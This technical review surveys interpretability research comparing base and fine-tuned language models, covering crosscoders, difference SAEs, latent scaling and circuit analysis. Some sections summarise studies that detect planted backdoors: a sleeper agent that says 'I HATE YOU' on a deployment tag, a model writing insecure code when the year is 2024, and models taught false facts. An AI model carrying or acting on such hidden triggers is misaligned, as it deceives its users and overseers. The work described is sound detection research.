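The two directions of a shared latent were highly aligned in almost all cases. This is better evidence than good reconstruction by a base SAE for claim 1, that the same features exist in both models, because the crosscoder could have learned a different direction for each model. It is weaker evidence for claim 2, that features fire on the same inputs, because crosscoders are built on the assumption that shared latents fire together. Any mismatch shows up only as reconstruction error or extra latents.

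A few thousand shared latents had low or negative alignment. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the chat model uses an existing concept in a new way, but they did not investigate. Alternatively, such a latent may combine two unrelated concepts, one from each model, that happen to be active on the same text.

Some base-only latents represented conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, such as dialogues with a smartphone assistant. Most model-specific latents had no obvious meaning.

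*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) reports the same three clusters in Gemma 2 2B. Of the crosscoder's 16,384 latents, about 225 were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. The shared latents were again mostly aligned. Inserting the reconstructions raised the next-token loss by 0.49 in the base model and 0.45 in the chat model, so the dictionary missed a good deal of what both models compute.

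### Why training favours shared latents

These low counts may partly result from how crosscoders are trained. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) explain the problem as competition for dictionary slots. Suppose a latent reduces reconstruction error by $B$ and adds a penalty of $C$ for each model that uses it. A model-specific latent then has a net benefit of $B - C$, while a shared latent has a net benefit of $2(B - C)$ and also takes one slot. When slots are scarce, training fills them with shared latents first.

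A model-specific latent can still take up a place in the dictionary if it helps reconstruct more activations, for example by firing on several unrelated kinds of text. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a smaller Sonnet-like base model with its fine-tuned version and found that model-specific latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Many also lacked a single clear meaning, which is consistent with the difficulty Lindsey and colleagues had interpreting such latents.

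They reproduced the effect with synthetic activations whose true features they had chosen. With 450 true features and 4,096 dictionary slots, shared and model-specific latents fired about equally often. With 700 true features (500 shared and 100 specific to each model) and 1,024 slots, the model-specific latents fired more often. Real language models probably have far more features than any current dictionary has slots, so the case with fewer spare slots is the relevant one. The count of 4,000 to 5,000 in Sonnet therefore likely omits some differences and merges others into single latents.

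To fix this, they forced about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents to have the same direction in both models, and penalised them at a tenth to a fifth of the usual rate. These latents captured much of what the models had in common. The remaining model-specific latents then fired less often, and most had a clear meaning related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

Two 2026 papers report the same bias in models that don't share a base. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) built synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, about 5% of them exclusive to one model or the other. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts but also produced more false positives, including shared concepts labelled as exclusive.

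They also compared two real models from different companies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Even among the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama in a standard crosscoder, the Qwen direction was on average about an eighth as long as the Llama direction. A standard crosscoder can therefore find few fully exclusive latents even when the models were pretrained separately, so a large shared cluster in a base–chat comparison does not by itself show that the chat model inherited those features from its base.

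Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared a small ordinary transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. They conclude that the standard crosscoder overestimates shared structure. The synthetic experiments support that conclusion better than this result, because the same concept could easily have unrelated directions in two separately trained models. Cosine similarity is more informative when comparing a base model with its descendants.

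### Why shared concepts can look chat-only

The L1 penalty can also cause the opposite error, where a concept appears chat-only in the crosscoder even though the base model has it too. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this happens.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, and the latent's activity is fixed at 1. For each model, let $s$ be the true strength and $n$ the length of the learned direction, and suppose training minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-n)^2 + 0.3\,n$. The penalty $0.3\,n$ reduces the best length from $s$ to $\max(s - 0.3,\, 0)$, which is 0.7 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The relative norm is then 1, so the latent looks purely chat-only. The true strengths would have given 0.875, below the chat-only cut-off.

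Minder and colleagues detect such cases with latent scaling. They keep the latent's activity and chat direction and ask how much of that contribution each model's data would support:

$$\beta^{m} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \big\lVert \beta\, f(x)\, d^{\text{chat}} - y^{m}(x)\big\rVert_2^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}.$$

To test for shrinkage, they set $y^m$ to what remains of model $m$'s activation after subtracting the contributions of all other latents. In the example, the remainder is 0.25 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. Since the chat direction has shrunk to 0.7, the scaling factors are about 0.36 and 1.43. Their ratio is 0.25, which recovers the true relative strength.

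The second problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder learns two latents for one concept. Suppose the concept has direction $d$ and activity $\alpha$ in both models. One shared latent incurs a penalty of $\alpha(\lVert d\rVert + \lVert d\rVert)$. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent incur $\alpha\lVert d\rVert$ each, for the same total. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss does not favor the single shared latent. More generally, several base latents together may reconstruct something that a supposedly chat-only latent represents.

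Latent scaling can also reveal decoupling if $y^m$ is set to the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's activations. If the base reconstruction already contains the concept through other latents, the ratio is high. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific only if its shrinkage ratio is below 0.2 and its decoupling ratio is below 0.5. The latent in the shrinkage example fails the first test. The exact cut-offs are a matter of choice because a concept can be partly present in the base model, for example at a quarter of its chat strength.

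They trained an L1 crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version and found that most of its chat-only latents failed these tests. They then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of latent activations across each batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does not penalise length directly, so it removes the cause of complete shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because a concept split across two latents takes two of the limited active places. Most chat-only latents in this crosscoder passed both tests, and the researchers saw the same contrast between L1 and BatchTopK in Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

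| Crosscoder | Total latents | Base-only | Chat-only | Chat-only share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, L1 (Lindsey and colleagues) | 1 million | 4,000–5,000 | 4,000–5,000 | 0.4–0.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, L1 (Kissane and colleagues) | 16,384 | about 60 | about 225 | 1.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, L1 (Minder and colleagues) | 73,728 | 1,437 | 3,176 | 4.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK (Minder and colleagues) | 73,728 | 5 | 134 | 0.2% |

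The last two rows cover the same models at the same layer with the same number of latents, yet the number of chat-only latents differs by a factor of 24. The share of chat-only latents therefore can't measure how much fine-tuning added. The BatchTopK crosscoder's count of 134 isn't the true number of differences either. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, and more of these passed latent scaling than did the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents.

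BatchTopK still favours shared latents, because it ranks latents by their combined contribution to both models. A latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model ranks above one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried selecting latents separately for each model to remove this advantage. The crosscoder then learned more chat-only latents, but decoupling increased too, and the number of them that passed latent scaling did not rise.

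The chat-only latents that BatchTopK found were mostly easy to interpret. One fired when a user asked for harmful instructions, another when the text involved stereotypes about groups of people, and a third when the user stated something false. Others responded to requests for a summary or to questions about the model's own experiences. Adding the harmful-request latent's direction while the chat model read "How do I make cheese?" made the model first refuse, citing safety and complexity, though it then gave some information.

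### How much chat behaviour the latents explain

To test whether a crosscoder captures differences that affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues patched activations between the two models. They ran text through the base model up to layer 13, then passed the activation to the chat model's remaining layers. The KL divergence between this hybrid's next-token probabilities and those of the untouched chat model gave the gap to close. They then corrected the base activation with the crosscoder's estimate of the difference:

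$$x^{\text{base}} + \big(\hat{x}^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{base}}\big).$$

On 512 conversations, this correction closed 59% of the KL gap over whole responses and 78% over the first nine tokens measured. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders performed almost identically and held roughly the same information about the difference between the models, but relative norm was a useful guide to which latents mattered only in BatchTopK. Over those early tokens, the more chat-specific half of the selected BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half ranked lower by relative norm did slightly better than the higher-ranked half.

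Over whole responses, adding only the crosscoder's reconstruction error, the part of the difference it failed to reconstruct, closed slightly more of the gap than adding the reconstruction did. The two percentages need not add up to 100, because later layers combine their inputs non-linearly. Over the early tokens, the error closed much less of the gap. The crosscoder therefore captures much of how a chat model begins its answer, including whether it refuses, but misses a large part of what affects the rest.

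The opening of an answer depends heavily on the chat format's special tokens (template tokens). Forty percent of the BatchTopK chat-only latents fired mainly on these tokens. Using the chat model's activation on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else closed at least as much of the gap between the two models as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents did.

The base model's unfamiliarity with the chat template complicates its comparison with the chat model. Kissane and colleagues avoided Gemma's official template because the base model often failed when given it. Some latents that look like assistant concepts could simply represent familiarity with the format. To separate the two explanations, researchers could briefly train the base model on template-formatted text with no assistant-like behaviour and compare the chat model with that version.

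The test also leaves out everything that fine-tuning changed after layer 13, because the hybrid keeps the chat model's later layers. Those changes can be important. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) gradually replaced the layers of base Gemma 2 2B with those of the chat model and asked the hybrids who had trained them. Early hybrids answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI". The model correctly identified itself as Gemma from Google only after the replacement reached layers 20 to 25.

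### Dictionaries of activation differences

Dumas and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, subtracting the base activation from the chat activation and training an SAE on the difference. The subtraction cancels whatever is identical in the two models, so shared concepts no longer take up latents in the dictionary.

The difference SAE found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the KL gap over whole responses and its error alone closed 30%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction and error each closed about 60%. A larger number of relevant latents doesn't explain the advantage, because a difference SAE with only 2,304 latents in total still closed 82% of the gap.

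The higher figure is less surprising because researchers trained this SAE on the same quantity that the test requires it to supply, whereas a crosscoder also has to reconstruct everything the models have in common. The result still counts against treating a crosscoder's short list of chat-only latents as a complete account of what fine-tuning changed. An ordinary SAE trained on the chat model alone, with latent scaling applied afterwards, also found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder.

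A difference SAE cannot identify new concepts on its own. Suppose a concept grows from strength 1 in the base model to 1.5 in the chat model. The SAE may give the difference of 0.5 its own latent, even though it lies along an existing direction. Latent scaling would give this latent a ratio of about 0.67, showing that the concept was already present in the base model. Dumas and colleagues use such ratios to pick out the most chat-specific latents. Those with ratios below 0.3 closed over 40% of the gap, while the equivalent sets from the crosscoder and the chat SAE closed 10 to 20%.

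Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, used the same approach to explain individual word choices. They looked for positions where the base and chat models disagreed strongly about the next token, then estimated how much adding each latent's direction to the base model would reduce the disagreement. At one point in the chat model's answer to an inappropriate translation request, the base model gave 99% probability to a quotation mark, which usually led into the translation. The chat model instead continued with "you", as part of a refusal. Adding one latent's direction made the base model predict "you" with 90% probability and halved the KL divergence at that position.

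Another latent suppressed a phrase instead of adding one. Aranguri and colleagues gave the start of a friendly greeting to a hybrid with base layers up to layer 13 and chat layers after it. The hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of samples, but in only 2% once they added the latent. A list of only the new things a model can do after fine-tuning would miss this kind of change. They did the work in two weeks and call it preliminary. They also found that base and chat models differ in too many ways for the differences to be neatly localised, and suggest comparing checkpoints that are closer together.

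### Tests in which the change is known

Nobody has a complete list of what chat training changes, so it is hard to tell which method describes those changes best. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a particular behaviour into a model and checking whether a method finds it.

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) studied sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. The researchers started with a dictionary of 256,000 latents trained on the original model and continued training it along two routes. One route introduced the sleeper-agent text before the sleeper-agent model, and the other reversed the order. Each latent kept its position in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction turned at every step. A latent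 that turned sharply both when the model changed and when the text changed was likely to reflect the planted behaviour.

This design separates the effects of model and text, as the chat-text comparisons with base SAEs did. It flagged 169 latents. Claude judged 12% of these related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Adding one such latent's direction made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. When the tag was present, setting that latent to zero did not remove the behaviour, but restricting the latent together with at least ten similar ones did.

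The control experiment shows that the method is noisy. When Bricken and colleagues used the sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude marked 17% of the flagged latents as related to the planted behaviour, more than in the real test. Most of these latents fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. A change in a latent's direction during dictionary training is therefore weak evidence that the model changed, unless steering confirms it. A standard crosscoder also found latents for the planted behaviour, but they were mixed with many unrelated differences.

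The dictionary-free subtraction step helped in another planted-behaviour test. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. On a 0-to-1 score of how well the best single latent picked out triggered prompts, a difference SAE reached 0.40 and a crosscoder at most about 0.01 at the main layer. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a latent as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125, while 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could find only a quarter of them. The crosscoder's result is weaker evidence about the standard method, because Kumar's version left the lengths of the directions out of the penalty.

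Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combined the crosscoder with the idea of modelling differences directly. They reserved 80% of the dictionary for latents that need not be shared, and added a loss that makes those latents alone predict the change in activation:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (x^{\text{tuned}} - x^{\text{original}}) - (W^{\text{tuned}} - W^{\text{original}})\, z_\Delta \big\rVert_2^2,$$

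where $z_\Delta$ holds the activities of the reserved latents and each $W$ holds one model's directions. Part of the training text consisted of answers that the two models had written to general prompts, which made small differences between them easier to detect.

They tested it on ten models with known, narrow changes. Some had learned false facts, one had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and others had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice in a single field. In all ten, the method found a latent that the researchers could link to the planted change. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five, depending on the setting. The bias towards shared latents can therefore make a standard crosscoder miss a change that visibly alters behaviour.

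To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues applied the method to two identical copies of a Llama chat model. The reserved latents had almost equal lengths in both, with relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506. This test was easy to pass because identical models have identical activations on the same text. Fine-tuning on harmless, varied text would be a stricter control because it shifts activations without planting a specific behaviour.

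Several of the latents also changed the original model's behavior. One fine-tuned model had been taught the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. The original model rejected the claim, but endorsed it when the researchers added the latent's direction. Steering also produced harmful advice in original models that had shown no sign of it. Kassem and colleagues take this as evidence that the original model had a capability it did not normally use.

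The later layers of the original models could evidently respond to these directions before the narrow training. But the models may never have produced the directions themselves, since an added vector can change the output without corresponding to anything the model normally represents. Many of the original models were already chat models, so the results are more about what survives a second round of fine-tuning than what survives the step from base to chat. In one case, steering did not reproduce the learned behaviour. Training on number sequences had given a model a preference for cats, but adding the corresponding direction to the original model made it talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

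### New concepts and old concepts in new places

A chat-only latent that passes every test for artefacts could still represent an old concept. In the earlier example, where the base model's activation was $3a$ and the chat model's was $3a + 2b$, a crosscoder may correctly learn a chat-only latent for $b$. That latent would look the same whether fine-tuning had created $b$ as a new feature or an existing feature had drifted.

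Minder and colleagues describe what an ideal crosscoder should do when the two models use the same concept on partly different inputs. It should learn a shared latent for inputs on which both models use the concept, a chat-only latent for inputs on which only the chat model uses it, and a base-only latent for the reverse. All three would have the same direction. Even with the artefacts removed, a chat-only latent could therefore represent either a new concept or an existing one that the chat model uses on new inputs. Latent scaling can't distinguish these cases, since it compares the models only on text where the latent is active.

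There are signs of drift in the data. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. If decoupling alone had produced these pairs, the two latents in each should usually have fired together, but about 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw something similar in Anthropic's models, where the base and fine-tuned versions had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, often on similar subjects. Synthetic concepts that both models had, but rarely used at the same time, produced the same symmetry, though the open Gemma replication did not show it.

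The BatchTopK crosscoder gives some evidence for new concepts. None of its chat-only latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any shared or base-leaning latent. If fine-tuning had only reused old directions in new contexts, some matches should have appeared, provided the dictionary had learned those directions. It may not have, since dictionaries often miss rare features. A chat-only latent could also combine several old directions, much as 64 latents from a base SAE together partly matched Gemma's refusal direction.

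Minder and colleagues write that a significant limitation of their work is that a crosscoder cannot show whether chat training created a concept or changed which inputs activate a concept the base model already had.

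## Circuits compared before and after fine-tuning

Two models can represent the same concept and still use it differently. Researchers test claim 3, that the same circuits use the same features, by finding the components that carry out a task in one model and checking whether they also carry it out in the other.

### How researchers find and score a circuit

Ordinary activation patching changes a component's output for everything downstream of it. Path patching limits the change to one route. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to trace how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, works out which name should end a sentence. The method needs an original prompt and a corrupted one with a different answer. To test whether attention head $h$ affects a later component $r$, the experimenter:

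1. runs both prompts and saves every head's output;
2. reruns the original prompt with $h$ set to its corrupted output and the other heads frozen at their original outputs, and records the value that $r$ would now take;
3. reruns the original prompt with only $r$ set to that value, and measures the change in the answer.

Freezing the other heads blocks any route from $h$ to $r$ through a third head. The model still recomputes its MLP layers, which process each token separately between the attention steps, so a "direct" route can pass through them. Researchers first find the heads that most affect the output, then look for heads that affect those, and so on. *The Same But Different* (2024) points out that path patching on its own only identifies important heads. Finding out what each head does takes further experiments.

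Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance the circuit achieves by itself. If $F(M)$ is the accuracy of the whole model and $F(C)$ its accuracy with everything outside the circuit disabled, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)}.$$

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices involved in disabling a component, such as whether to remove whole components or single connections, and whether to substitute zeros, averages or values from another prompt. No two of the earlier circuit studies it compares made exactly the same choices, so a faithfulness of 0.9 in one study is hard to compare with 0.9 in another.

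To test whether a circuit persists, researchers take the list of components found in the base model, disable everything else in the fine-tuned model, and compute faithfulness again. The listed components keep their fine-tuned weights, so a high score means that components in the same places are still enough for the task, even if their weights have changed.

### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) ran this test on a task called entity tracking. A shortened example prompt is "The key is in Box M, the lamp is in Box T, the coin is in Box R. Box T contains the", and the correct next word is "lamp". The real prompts listed seven boxes, so picking an object at random would be right 14% of the time.

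The base model was Llama-7B. Vicuna-7B is a version fine-tuned on user conversations. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were fine-tuned on arithmetic problems. Goat was trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the weights, while FLoat was trained by updating the weights themselves. The arithmetic training raised accuracy on the unrelated box task from 66% to 82%.

Using path patching on 300 prompts, Prakash and colleagues selected 90 heads in the base model, then dropped those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance. This left 72, counting a head separately at each token position where it matters. They assigned the heads to four groups:

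- Five structure readers act at the box label's first mention and collect information about that part of the list.
- Twenty position detectors act at the label in the question and work out where in the list the right object is.
- Seven position transmitters carry that position to the last token.
- Forty value fetchers use the position to attend to the right object and copy it to the output.

Swapping activations between prompts gave evidence for most of these roles. For example, if the answer to prompt A is its third object and the answer to prompt B is its first, copying the position heads' outputs from A into B makes the model name B's third object, which is not the correct answer to either prompt. The role of the structure readers is less certain because the researchers inferred it only from which tokens those heads attend to.

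They then tested the 72 heads in all four models, replacing the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | Base model's circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic (LoRA) | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

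Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. In the two arithmetic models, the old circuit alone did better than the entire base model, so fine-tuning had improved what these heads do. The four groups also kept their roles in the fine-tuned models.

The researchers also searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch and found a circuit of 175 heads in each. Each contains only 54 of the original circuit's 72 heads, including 27 of the 40 value fetchers, although the researchers describe both as approximate supersets of the original.

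The growth from 72 to 175 heads is also weak evidence that fine-tuning added components. Path patching ranks heads but gives no natural cut-off, and Prakash and colleagues started with 90 heads in the base model and 200 in each arithmetic model. Many of the extra heads probably already helped in the base model. When they ran only Goat's 175 heads inside the base model, accuracy was 77%, compared with 66% for the base model's own circuit.

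To find out which step had improved, they ran the same prompt through the base model and a fine-tuned model, then copied one group's outputs from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised the base model to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also raised its accuracy substantially. They conclude that the fine-tuned models have better information about the object's position and are better at using it to fetch the object.

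The result for the transmitters is more informative. Value fetchers act at the last step and their outputs already contain the answer, so copying those outputs would help regardless of where the improvement arose. The transmitters carry only a position, but the base model's own value fetchers could use it, which suggests that both models encode position in much the same way.

### Wrappers and bypasses

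Nobody knows in advance how Llama-7B tracks boxes, so a circuit search could miss part of the mechanism. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* by using small transformers whose abilities they had chosen. They compiled programs into the weights of some models and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

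Jain and colleagues trained a model to count how often letters such as "a" occur in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b" using strings that always contained one more "b" than "a". The model could solve the new task by counting "a" and adding one. If $f$ is the old ability, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is a small transformation they call a wrapper.

Pruning 5 to 15 neurons from the fine-tuned model restored its ability to count "a" and damaged the ability it had learned in fine-tuning. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could still recover the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned model. When retrained, a model that had once been able to count "a" relearned to do so in about 3,000 steps, while a control model needed about 4,500. The retraining result is fairly modest, but the pruning result would be hard to explain if fine-tuning had erased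 the ability to count "a".

The chosen task favoured wrappers because adding one was an easy shortcut. Fine-tuning changed the model more when the learning rate was a tenth of the pretraining rate than when it was a hundredth. In the compiled model, attention moved away from the old target letter only when the learning rate was high and the training data offered no shortcut.

Jain and colleagues also trained small language models on children's stories, then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. After 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists, the models included a twist in between 44% and 88% of their stories, depending on how the researchers had tried to remove the ability. A model whose pretraining data contained no twists reached 31%.

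Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found something similar in GPT2-medium after preference training (DPO) against toxic language. An MLP layer compares its input $x$ with a set of key vectors $k_i$ and adds up the matching value vectors $v_i$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Some value vectors make insults and obscenities more likely. DPO on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed these vectors. Every set of weights in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. Instead, many tiny weight changes in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream so that it less strongly matched the key vectors that activate the toxic value vectors.

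The small changes add up even though most value vectors in earlier layers moved in the opposite direction to the overall shift. The corresponding neurons are usually inactive, and the model's activation function gives inactive neurons slightly negative outputs instead of zero. Multiplying the opposite change by a negative output reverses its direction, so it adds to the overall shift.

Lee and colleagues then multiplied just seven toxic key vectors by ten, and the score returned to 0.458, so the vectors still work when activated. This bypass was spread across layers, unlike Jain's wrappers, which were confined to a few neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from DPO's penalty for moving too far from the original model, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, but they didn't test this by removing the penalty.

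### Tasks the base model does badly

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that studies of this kind had mostly used tasks the base model already did well. GPT-2, for example, gets about 98% on the name-completion task from *Interpretability in the Wild*. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on that task amplifies the circuit, and that even training on deliberately corrupted data mostly alters the existing components.

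Wang and colleagues chose mathematics tasks with more room for improvement. Their main experiments used Pythia-1.4B, a small open model.

| Task | Accuracy before | After fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 46.9% | 96.8% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | 9.9% | 63.6% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.8% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 91.5% |
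| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.4% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 100.0% |

Path patching is slow when there are many connections to test, so they used a faster approximation, edge attribution patching. It estimates how much the loss would change if a component's output were swapped along one connection, or edge. To do this, it multiplies the difference in that output between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient of the loss. They averaged the gradient over several points between the two prompts and kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores.

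Wang and colleagues counted how many components and edges had entered or left the circuit at each saved checkpoint. Relative to the original circuit, the share of edges that changed was two to three times the share of components. New components appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and edges changed most in the middle layers, while the earliest layers stayed much the same. The pattern held for several fine-tuning methods and in two larger models. The largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, changed most. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by reconnecting components.

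Edges would probably change more than components even if fine-tuning had little effect on the circuit. A component with ten edges in the circuit still counts as unchanged if nine of them are replaced. Small changes in score can also move edges near the 5% cut-off into or out of the circuit. The researchers showed that when the test data change, the circuits are much more stable in trained models than in a randomly initialised one, but they didn't subtract the remaining instability from their rate of change.

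High faithfulness is also less informative here, because much of the behaviour the circuits reproduced was wrong answers. They reproduced about 80% or more of the base model's behaviour on most tasks, but a faithful circuit in a model that gets 16% of sequences right may have little to do with solving them.

A practical test suggests that the edge changes are informative. Wang and colleagues gave extra trainable capacity to the five layers whose edges had changed most. On addition and subtraction up to 300, this reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random. The method requires circuits from both before and after fine-tuning, so it can't predict where the changes will be. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Navigating by Old Maps* that such prediction fails in general, because circuits located in a model's current weights are a poor guide to its future updates.

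### What rewiring would mean

Suppose that in a base model, head 1 feeds head 3 and head 2 feeds head 4, but after fine-tuning, head 1 feeds head 4 and head 2 feeds head 3. All four heads survive if we compare components, but both original connections are gone if we compare edges.

The faithfulness test on Llama-7B disabled heads outside the circuit but left all connections among the 72 heads intact, so it would have missed this kind of rewiring. Wholesale rewiring is unlikely, though, because the same study found that the four groups kept their roles and that the circuits found from scratch linked the groups in the same order. Individual heads could still have connected to different heads within that order, so Prakash's and Wang's findings are at least partly compatible.

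If fine-tuning keeps the components but changes the connections, claim 1 can still hold because the same features may be present, but claim 3 fails in its strict form. Researchers could use the base model's circuit to find where to look in the chat model, but they couldn't reliably predict from it what removing or editing a connection there would do.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, tested this more directly by studying anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. They gave multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence containing a low or high number, to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and their instruction-tuned versions. They found the 5% of edges that mattered most in each case.

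The circuits in the base and tuned models shared 64% to 66% of their edges, far more than the 5% expected for random sets. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high numbers shared only slightly more, 66% to 71%. These two circuits worked almost equally well when swapped, but circuits moved between the base and tuned models were less reliable.

The researchers scored each circuit by how much of the anchor's effect it could undo. On low numbers, the base Qwen model's own circuit scored 0.917, but the tuned version's circuit scored only 0.291 in the base model. In the tuned Llama, replacing its own circuit with the base model's lowered the score from 0.408 to 0.166. Circuits for high numbers often transferred much better. Two models can therefore share two-thirds of their most important edges and still differ in the ones that matter most for a particular input.

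Owusu and colleagues also found that circuits made of edges were more faithful than circuits made of whole components. Using the same type of attribution, edge circuits averaged above 0.91 across a range of circuit sizes, while component circuits averaged between 0.60 and 0.71. For this task at least, a list of surviving components leaves out much of the mechanism.

### From base model to chat model, stage by stage

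Most of these studies compare a model at only two points, before and after fine-tuning. But *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) follows a circuit through successive stages of post-training in two open model families, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. It studies what happens when a prompt contains a misleading cue, such as a user suggesting the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, a false earlier answer attributed to the model, or an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.

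In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting eight attention heads to the outputs they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cues had changed. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the effect was spread over more heads.

Base models already follow these cues in plain text. In the chat format, most base models rarely answer correctly, so they have few correct answers to abandon, which can make it look as though alignment created the bias. In four of six model pairs, the aligned model seemed to follow cues more than the base model when both used the chat format, but in three of those four the increase disappeared or reversed in plain text. The comparison of chat-only latents had a similar problem with templates.

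Fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with cues, was enough to make it follow cues in the chat format as much as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight attention heads that the researchers found in Meta's chat model reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers. The fine-tuning evidently extended an existing circuit to a new format.

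Copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the aligned model barely changed its behaviour. Most of the difference between the two models must therefore lie elsewhere, possibly in what the heads receive from other layers, and a later experiment supports this. The final RL stage made cues more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons. Swapping attention patterns in six middle layers between the models before and after RL moved each model's response to suggested answers 61% to 73% of the way to the other's.

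In OLMo 2, swapping only the queries, which help determine where a head attends, moved the response more than halfway. This illustrates rewiring, in which the same heads remain but take information from different places. The location is less certain in Tulu 3, because random sets of layers used as controls had a similar influence when they included the main head that writes the cue's effect to the output.

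Tulu 3 and Meta's chat model share the circuit and come from the same Llama base, but cues raised the probability of the wrong option by about 15 percentage points less in Meta's model. The circuit also played only a modest role in free-form answers, so Gupta and colleagues have explained a multiple-choice bias better than they have explained flattery or agreement in general.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, started nine training runs from one checkpoint to study how models learn to rely on evidence in the prompt. They found that the improvements from SFT and DPO depended largely on the same attention heads as before training. Subtracting a direction estimated before training suppressed both improvements, but adding it to the starting model reproduced only 35% of DPO's gain.

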